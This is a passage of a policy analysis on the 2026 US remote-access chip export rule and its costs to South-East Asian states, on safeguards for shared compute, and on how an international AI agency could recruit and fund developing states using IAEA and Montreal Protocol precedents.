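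The comparison with AI is still loose. Nuclear aid helped states gain a capability they lacked, but China has had the equivalent capability in AI for years, so these studies are almost no help in estimating how much easing controls would speed up its progress. A developing state with trained physicists and a research reactor had much of what it needed for a first bomb, whereas one with trained programmers and 1,000 chips is still a long way from a frontier model. A nuclear weapons programme also takes years and usually requires a government's decision, but anyone with access to a dangerous model can misuse it the same day. Nuclear history gives a sponsor reason to look hard at recipients with military rivals, even when the help is modest, but it isn't a basis for estimating how large the risk from AI aid would be.

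### The American rule of November 2026

The United States now has a rule aimed at both dangers. For years its export controls covered chips but not their remote use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that cloud computing was outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence to receive advanced chips, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026), but the same company could rent those chips from somebody else.

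The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 ended most of that. Under the rule, set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get the licence. Data centres that already served them have until 17 February 2027 to get one or "face future export restrictions".

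A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A data centre that rented all 1,000 chips in the grant to Chinese companies would exceed it. To stop companies from dividing a large job among several sites, BIS adds together the totals for data centres that share work over a network.

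The other main part now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

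| Case | Is a licence necessary? |
|---|---|
| A data centre in any foreign country supplies Chinese companies above the limit | Yes |
| A Chinese company rents chips in a data centre in the United States | No |
| A Chinese online shop uses foreign chips to recommend products | No |
| A Malaysian company imports advanced chips for its own use | Yes |
| An American company imports the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia | No, but BIS must get regular reports |

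The exception for data centres inside the United States, which Stan attributes to Bloomberg, makes more sense than it may seem to if the test is whether access can be reversed, because American authorities can reach the operator and cut off the customer. Chinese companies may dislike being exposed to a cutoff, but a sponsor that wanted to give China some relief could expand this kind of access with less risk than any other.

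The rule also gives factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip made for a designer in a restricted country is not a controlled data-centre chip. It formally repeals Biden's AI diffusion rule, which nobody ever enforced. It warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties, including import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips.

### What denying China cost other countries

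Four of the five named countries, all except Singapore, are middle-income, and together they have about 600 million people. They are among the developing states with the best chance of hosting large data centres, but the rule has made it harder for them to do so.

Malaysia has the most to lose. It had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Even before the rule came out, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stopped (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). A former project manager in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under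 contract in South-East Asia might never open.

Nvidia then went further than the rule required. It told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. A licence would be of little use to a Malaysian university that wants chips for its own research if the supplier had stopped shipping.

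Chinese customers were going to use much of the lost capacity, so local people lose only part of it. Operators that lose those customers may also rent their existing chips to local users more cheaply. But the Chinese contracts helped to pay for power lines and buildings, so fewer new data centres will probably open. Many of the new ones will belong to American cloud providers because of the exemption for American companies. Malaysians may still get computing power but have less control over it.

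Washington had a real problem with restricted chips reaching China. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had arrived there, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling and the rest of the server, that would be around a million chips. Earlier reports put smuggling at $1 billion, which would buy only about 33,000 chips, so the true amount is very uncertain. SemiAnalysis also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule.

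Malaysia's government has tried to satisfy both sides. Mustaffa reports that it told data centres not to serve Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Washington blacklisted on 24 November, along with six related firms, over the risk of diversion. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts American conditions on chips that American companies produce in Malaysia, but will not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing there and making chips for their own markets.

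The episode shows a risk for a sponsor that makes offers to both rival powers and developing states. If Washington promised Indonesia a regional data centre while BIS could still hold up the chips, Indonesia would have reason to doubt the promise. One remedy would be to judge data centres individually. A centre in Jakarta that accepted an AI agency's checks could get a general licence, whatever BIS thought of the rest of the country. Careful operators would then benefit from an agency, and a country would no longer lose access because of one company's conduct.

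### Safeguards on shared compute and models

A sponsor that delivers chips can ask for proof that they are still where it sent them, which the timing check in Belfield's plan would provide. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An answer that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out anywhere in mainland China. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

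The check is too coarse to distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Johor. It also depends on a secret key stored on the chip that nobody can copy to another machine. If a chip stops responding, inspectors would have to visit to find out whether it has been smuggled away or has just lost power, which happens often in some of the countries that most need help. Above all, the check can't detect remote use, such as a customer in Hangzhou using a chip in Kuala Lumpur.

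Customer checks address that last problem. According to the Federal Register, when Washington opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, it required buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. It also required applicants to list remote users in China and seven other places. The November rule requires data centres to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. Such checks catch careless evasion, but a convincing front company can still pass them, and an honest customer can resell its computing time.

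Poorer governments may lack the records to do this. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington in December for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips because his officials lacked proper records, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). An AI agency could help by running the chip registry that Belfield proposes, which would cost far less than a data centre. Companies would object to foreign governments seeing their purchases, so the agency might have to answer questions about individual chips without showing the whole list.

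Metered use would suit grants especially well. The operator of a shared data centre records how many chips each project uses at once and for how long, and software enforces a limit. If no project could use more than 50 chips for more than a week, the largest run would be about 1.2 × 10²² operations, under a hundredth of what the whole 1,000-chip grant could do in 90 days. A team could adapt a language model or analyse medical scans within that limit. It could not secretly repeat DeepSeek's training run unless it combined hundreds of projects under different names, which customer checks might detect.

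A meter measures the amount of computing, not its purpose. A harmful adaptation of an open-weight model could fit easily within the limit of 50 chips, while a harmless weather model might need more. The operator could require approval for certain models or inspect suspicious jobs, but researchers would then have to show their work to a foreign body. Software metering also works only while a trusted operator runs the machines. Chips with built-in metering would still be metered in an untrusted owner's hands, but they aren't ready.

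A sponsor can restrict access to the more dangerous models, as *Beyond the Binary* recommends, and give extra functions only to known users such as a national cybersecurity team. If it places a strong model in a recipient's data centre, it also has to trust the centre's security. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, identified 38 ways to attack the systems that protect a model's weights, and even leading AI companies struggle to defend against a determined government. Hosting a frontier model in a developing state would therefore probably require the sponsor's or the agency's own staff on site.

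Some designers would go further and make chips that stop working unless someone renews their permission every few months. This would make a delivered chip almost as easy to withdraw as a cloud credit, but it would also take away the independence that makes the chip attractive. China would almost certainly refuse such chips, given its suspicions about back doors in the H20. A developing state might accept them if the agency issued the renewals under published rules and could refuse one only after finding a violation, so that a quarrel with Washington could not by itself shut down its hospitals' computers.

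## What developing states' membership is worth, and who would pay for it

An AI agency could begin with the United States and China as its only members, as Scher and colleagues propose, and settle limits on frontier AI before anyone else joins. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a UN panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. A deal between them would cover about 90% of that power from the start, and two governments should be able to agree on a text faster than 193 could.

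People who want developing states in from the start reply that two countries have no right to set rules for everyone else, and that AI companies could escape the rules by moving abroad. The two countries might also need other governments sooner than one would expect from the figures. Chinese companies rent much of their best computing power in South-East Asia, so inspectors checking a Chinese training run might have to ask Malaysia to let them in.

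The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for starting with two rival powers. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, and other states, including Mexico, won stronger promises on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament only after that. The superpowers wrote most of the treaty, but they had to strengthen these promises before others would sign.

### Which states could make a difference

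A country can host a haven for frontier AI only if it has enough electricity. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 140 megawatts, or about 1.2 terawatt-hours a year. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam could supply that. Chad and Sierra Leone each generate less than that in total. Kenya is in between, since 140 megawatts is about 6% of its peak demand. Microsoft and G42 planned a data centre there that would use a gigawatt, more than 40% of peak demand, but the project has reportedly stalled, according to IFP, an American think tank.

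Controlling an important input also gives a state bargaining power, though usually less than it appears to. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it stopped exporting the metal for about eight months. The price more than doubled, but chip production continued. Malaysia probably has more leverage, because its factories do roughly 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing, and chipmakers could not quickly move that work.

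By this test, perhaps a dozen developing states could damage an agency by staying out. IFP calls Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria "swing states" with good reason to deal with both Washington and Beijing, and would focus American export support on countries such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia.

The other hundred or more states matter mainly as a group. If most of them joined, it would be harder to dismiss the agency as a cartel, and a company looking for a lenient jurisdiction would have fewer to choose from. But safety might not be their reason for joining. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Xiao (2026) likewise argues in *China's vision for global AI governance* that uses of AI in health, farming and education often matter more to developing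 countries than debates over frontier models.

### The offers of 2026

China made its bid on 16 July, when 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Ten of the countries were African and 12 Asian, and Russia, Brazil and Cuba also signed (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, followed at the end of the month (Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). On 9 November China's foreign ministry said WAICO had 38 founding members and China had been the first to ratify the agreement, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). The ministry was still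 working to get the organisation running.

Xi Jinping announced a package for developing countries the day after the signing. bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026) lists Beijing's five-year promises: 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, cooperation centres with six regional blocs, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The warnings could save lives, but the training would provide only about eight places per country per year if divided evenly among 130 developing countries.

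WAICO seems to ask for very little in return. The RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications regulators, lists WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The document mentions no inspections or limits on training.

Washington has three overlapping offers. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. The partnership had 25 signatories by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), and a separate AI Opportunity Statement had 35. The statement's text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, consists of intentions. The signatories "intend to work together" to expand access to compute, and they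 support light, "pro-growth" regulation.

The third offer, the American AI exports programme, dates from an executive order of July 2025. American companies propose packages of chips, models, applications and security, and the federal government supports the packages it chooses with finance, faster export licences and diplomatic help. IFP calculates that the two likely lenders have about $305 billion to spend over six years, but that money also has to cover energy, transport and everything else they finance.

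| Offer | What it gives | What it asks | What it has delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO and China's five-year package | Training, regional centres and weather warnings | Cooperation on standards | 38 founding members; the organisation is still being set up |
| Pax Silica | Joint supply-chain projects and a planned $250 million fund | Non-binding support for trusted suppliers | Declarations and working groups; no confirmed spending from the fund |
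| AI Opportunity Statement | Intentions on investment and compute | Light regulation | 35 signatures |
| US exports programme | American AI systems, with loans and faster licences | Payment, and reliance on American suppliers | Its call for proposals was months late in early 2026 |

The Pax Silica Fund is easy to overrate. In *Trump administration's 'Pax Silica' fund*, Kuo reports hopes that allies might add up to $1 trillion in investment to the American $250 million. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million had been spent. A related project to track cargo through Panama, worth up to $50 million, had no confirmed winner by 17 November. On 15 November, ten Pax Silica governments signed a further declaration in San Francisco, and India was the only developing state among them.

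China's best offer may be its free AI models, but anyone can download them, so they win China goodwill without giving a government a reason to join WAICO. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes Chinese officials pitching the models to ministers from countries such as Pakistan and Zambia at the July meetings in Geneva. Some officials there were wary. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe rather than a Chinese-built system, and a Tanzanian official said that "America leads the pack" three weeks before Tanzania joined WAICO.

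### How rival offers change the price

In July, Kazakhstan was reportedly the only country to have signed both WAICO's founding agreement and the American AI statement. The minister who signed the statement also took Kazakhstan into Pax Silica, according to the government's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. Three weeks later, at WAICO's launch, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host its Central Asian office, according to Caixin Global. According to Akorda, the presidential press service, Tokayev's stated aim is that "no country should remain only a consumer" of AI.

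Washington may make countries choose between American and Chinese AI initiatives. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives* cites a Reuters report on an unsent State Department letter, drafted for the 35 partners, with the warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Other parts of the department were less strict. Its grant notice, *NOFO FY26 Pax Silica AI Assistance Project 2*, lists Indonesia and Vietnam among the priority countries, even though both have signed up to WAICO.

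If the AI agency's sponsor also issued an ultimatum, it would have to offer developing states more to join. The state in the earlier illustration valued the regime at 1, put the cost of complying at 1 and had an outside option worth 1.5. Suppose that option is a Chinese package. If the state can keep the package after joining, it gets the 1.5 either way, and almost any payment will persuade it to join. If it has to give the package up, it needs an expected payment of 1.5, so a sponsor with a 75% chance of delivering has to promise 2. A sponsor that wants members should therefore let them keep what China gives them. It would insist on exclusivity only if it cared more about weakening WAICO than about gaining members.

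Exclusive offers also lead the two powers to bid against each other. If China would pay up to $50 million for Indonesia's allegiance and the United States up to $200 million (both figures are invented), the United States would have to pay just over $50 million, whatever it would cost Indonesia to follow the rules. If the two powers sponsored an agency together, the bidding would end and the price would fall. Developing states therefore have reason to get their benefits in writing before the United States and China reach a deal.

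Playing two bidders against each other can also go wrong. In December 1955 the United States and Britain offered Egypt $70 million in grants for the Aswan High Dam, alongside a $200 million World Bank loan. Egypt was buying arms from the Soviet bloc and hoped for better terms. The United States withdrew its offer the following July, and Egypt did not get Soviet money for the dam until 1958.

Both current bids also make an agency with inspectors look demanding by comparison, because neither asks for inspections. The American bid, set out in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), presents American exports as a path to "real AI sovereignty" and rejects global governance. A country that has promised Washington light regulation might hesitate to join a body that licenses training runs.

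### When Washington suspended access to Claude

In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most advanced models over security concerns, bne IntelliNews reports. It did this by suddenly imposing export controls on the Mythos and Fable models, causing "massive disruptions" for foreign companies and governments that relied on them, according to Capelouto. That month, 34 other governments joined a US statement on expanding access to AI.

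Developing states had long worried that the owner of a hosted model could cut off access, but here the order came from the owner's government. A better contract with Anthropic would not have helped, because the company has to obey American export law. The controls seem to have affected foreign users in general, so good relations with Washington would not have protected a country either.

IFP had recommended cloud services for the exports programme partly because American providers can revoke access and customers find it hard to leave. Both features benefit the United States, but after June a foreign health ministry could see them as reasons to buy something else. Cameron Kerry of Brookings argued in July that the embargo had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. Weeks after the suspension, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Washington could not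 switch off.

In July, Guterres asked for "locked-in access" for developing countries. To provide it, Washington would have to exempt an AI agency's members from sudden controls, or at least promise them notice, and that promise would be only as reliable as the law behind it. An agency could also keep an open-weight model ready on its own machines, so that a clinic, for example, could keep working with a less capable model if access were cut off.

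### What a modest package would cost

A rough estimate helps show whether money is the real obstacle. It assumes that every ten developing states share a regional data centre with 1,000 H100-class chips, and that each state also gets training, a small technical office to test AI products and deal with inspectors, and 10,000 subscriptions to a leading model for its civil servants. The chip and subscription prices below are from 2025, and the other unit prices are round assumptions.

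| Item | Arithmetic | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 × $31,000 | $31 million |
| Networking and storage | 20% of the chips' price | $6 million |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | 1.4 megawatts × $12 million | $17 million |
| Electricity | 1,400 kilowatts × 43,800 hours × $0.12 | $7 million |
| Staff and spare parts | 30 people at $60,000 a year, plus 5% of the equipment's price a year | $18 million |
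| **Regional centre, shared by ten states** | | **$79 million** |
| Training | 200 people a year × $5,000 | $5 million |
| Technical office | 15 people at $60,000 a year | $4.5 million |
| Subscriptions | 10,000 × $240 a year | $12 million |
| **National part, for each state** | | **$21.5 million** |

Each state's tenth of the data centre costs $7.9 million, which brings the package to about $29 million per state over five years, or $6 million a year. For 130 states, 13 centres would cost $1.0 billion and the national parts $2.8 billion, for a total of $3.8 billion, or about $765 million a year.

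The subscriptions are the largest item and the easiest to withdraw. Without them, the total would fall to about $2.3 billion, less than the $3 billion fund that Guterres proposed. The regional centres could replace them by running an open-weight model. By the earlier estimate for DeepSeek's R1, 1,000 chips could serve about 10,000 users at once, enough for all 100,000 civil servants if no more than a tenth used the model at the same time. But researchers would then have to wait until the evening to use the chips.

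Governments could afford this. Under the UN's current scale for sharing costs, the United States would pay 22%, or about $168 million a year, and China 20%, or about $153 million. A levy of around 0.12% on the $650 billion that IFP expects America's largest cloud companies to invest in AI in 2026 would also cover the whole package.

The package would do little to attract the states whose absence would do the most harm. For Malaysia, $6 million a year is trivial compared with the money going into its data centres. The American rule of November covers Malaysia, Brazil and Indonesia, and all three would gain far more from reliable chip licences than from the package. But only Washington can grant most of these licences, and it would first have to trust an agency's checks.

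### Two funds with long records

The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget, to which every member must contribute. It pays for technical cooperation mainly from a separate fund of voluntary contributions. Members agree on a target for this fund each year, which was around €90 million in the early 2020s, and have usually paid about 90% of it or more.

The record is good, but the amount promised is small. €90 million a year, divided among the roughly 150 countries and territories that the IAEA helps, is about €600,000 each, a tenth of the package above. Developing states have complained for decades that inspections get guaranteed money while assistance depends on donors' goodwill, and they regularly ask for "sufficient, assured and predictable" funding. Donors also like to choose which projects they fund. In 2010, the United States pledged an extra $50 million over five years for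 peaceful uses of nuclear technology, outside the main fund.

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a better model. Rich members must contribute in shares based on the UN scale, and they negotiate the total every three years. They pledged roughly $4 billion between 1991 and 2020 and paid well over 90% of it. For 2024–26 they agreed on a budget of $965 million, or about $320 million a year.

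The fund began as the price of getting China and India to join the treaty. Both had stayed out of the original agreement, and together they could have built enough refrigerators using ozone-destroying chemicals to cancel out everyone else's cuts. In 1990 the treaty's members created a fund of $160 million, with another $80 million to follow once the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Their bargaining power came from what they might build later, and so would that of a developing state that could one day host a large AI cluster.

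The ozone fund pays only the extra cost of complying with the treaty, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Many of its agreements release the money in instalments after someone has verified that the country met its targets, and deduct some if it missed them. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out became costly too.

An AI agency could easily copy this for the technical office in the package, because the office's costs are known. The extra cost of a limit on training would be much harder to calculate, because nobody knows what a country would have earned from a model it never built. The ozone fund also had the advantage that companies in donor countries made the replacement chemicals and profited from the switch. American cloud companies might support an AI fund for the same reason, if it spent the money with them.

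### Uniform or tailored payments

A sponsor could offer every developing state the same terms or bargain with each one separately. The political scientists Alexander Thompson and Daniel Verdier analyse this choice in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Regime Design* (2014). A single treaty takes far less negotiating than separate deals, but terms generous enough for the most reluctant state give all the others more than they need to join, which separate deals avoid. Governments can also combine the two by adding side deals for the most reluctant states to a common treaty.

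In an invented example, 100 of 130 states would join for $20 million each, 25 for $50 million and five for $500 million. Paying all of them $500 million would cost $65 billion. Paying each state its own price would cost $5.75 billion, plus the cost of 130 negotiations. Offering 125 states a standard $50 million and the other five special terms would cost $8.75 billion. That is $3 billion more than full tailoring, but it avoids 125 negotiations, so it is the best choice only if those negotiations would cost more than $24 million each.

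Full tailoring looks cheapest on those figures, but it requires the sponsor to know each state's price, and every government would claim to be one of the five expensive states. A generous side deal can also lead other states to ask for the same. After India got its nuclear waiver in 2008, Pakistan asked for one too and didn't get it. China then agreed to build Pakistan more reactors anyway, saying that an older agreement covered them.

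Published criteria would reduce both problems. An agency could tie payments to things outsiders can measure, such as income, the number of AI specialists in government or the capacity of a country's data centres. Kenya might still resent a larger grant to Indonesia, but it could see the formula used to set the amount and argue about that formula.

### Two menus in one agency

An agency trying to recruit both groups would offer the rival powers chips, mutual checks and a council of their own, and developing states compute, models, money and training. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how much resentment two classes of membership can cause. India, which is not one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, has never signed it, and in 1998 its government's envoy Jaswant Singh called the two-class system "nuclear apartheid". In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear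 weapons, largely out of frustration that the five had not disarmed. Yet almost every country has stayed in the older treaty, so members can resent a regime for decades and still prefer staying to leaving.

The Montreal Protocol also has two classes of member, but it has caused much less bitterness. Its developing members got money and about ten extra years to phase out the main ozone-depleting chemicals, but they had to reach the same end point as everyone else. Their status depended on how much of the chemicals they used per person, and the treaty did not permanently reserve the dangerous product for rich countries. South Korea and Singapore qualified as developing members but agreed not to draw on the fund.

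An AI agency could follow that example by giving poorer members lighter duties and more help, and by letting any state move to the other group when it passes a published threshold. Limits on frontier training are harder to make equal. If the United States and China kept their existing large models and capped everyone's future training, Brazil would lose the chance to catch up and would have a complaint much like India's.

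The offers made to the rival powers and to developing states would also affect how much each group asked for. A ban on powerful open-weight models, for instance, would add to developing states' demands. If Washington licensed more chips for China during a shortage, fewer would be left for regional data centres. The two powers could negotiate their own inspections in private, but developing states would have a strong claim to vote on anything that changed what they could buy or download. On the ozone fund's committee, developed and developing countries have seven members each, and a contested decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group.

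China would have to decide whether to join as a developing state or as a rival AI power. It speaks alongside the G77 at the UN and has received more money than any other country from the Montreal Protocol's ozone fund. In an AI agency, however, it would be a capable rival and would owe one of the two largest contributions.
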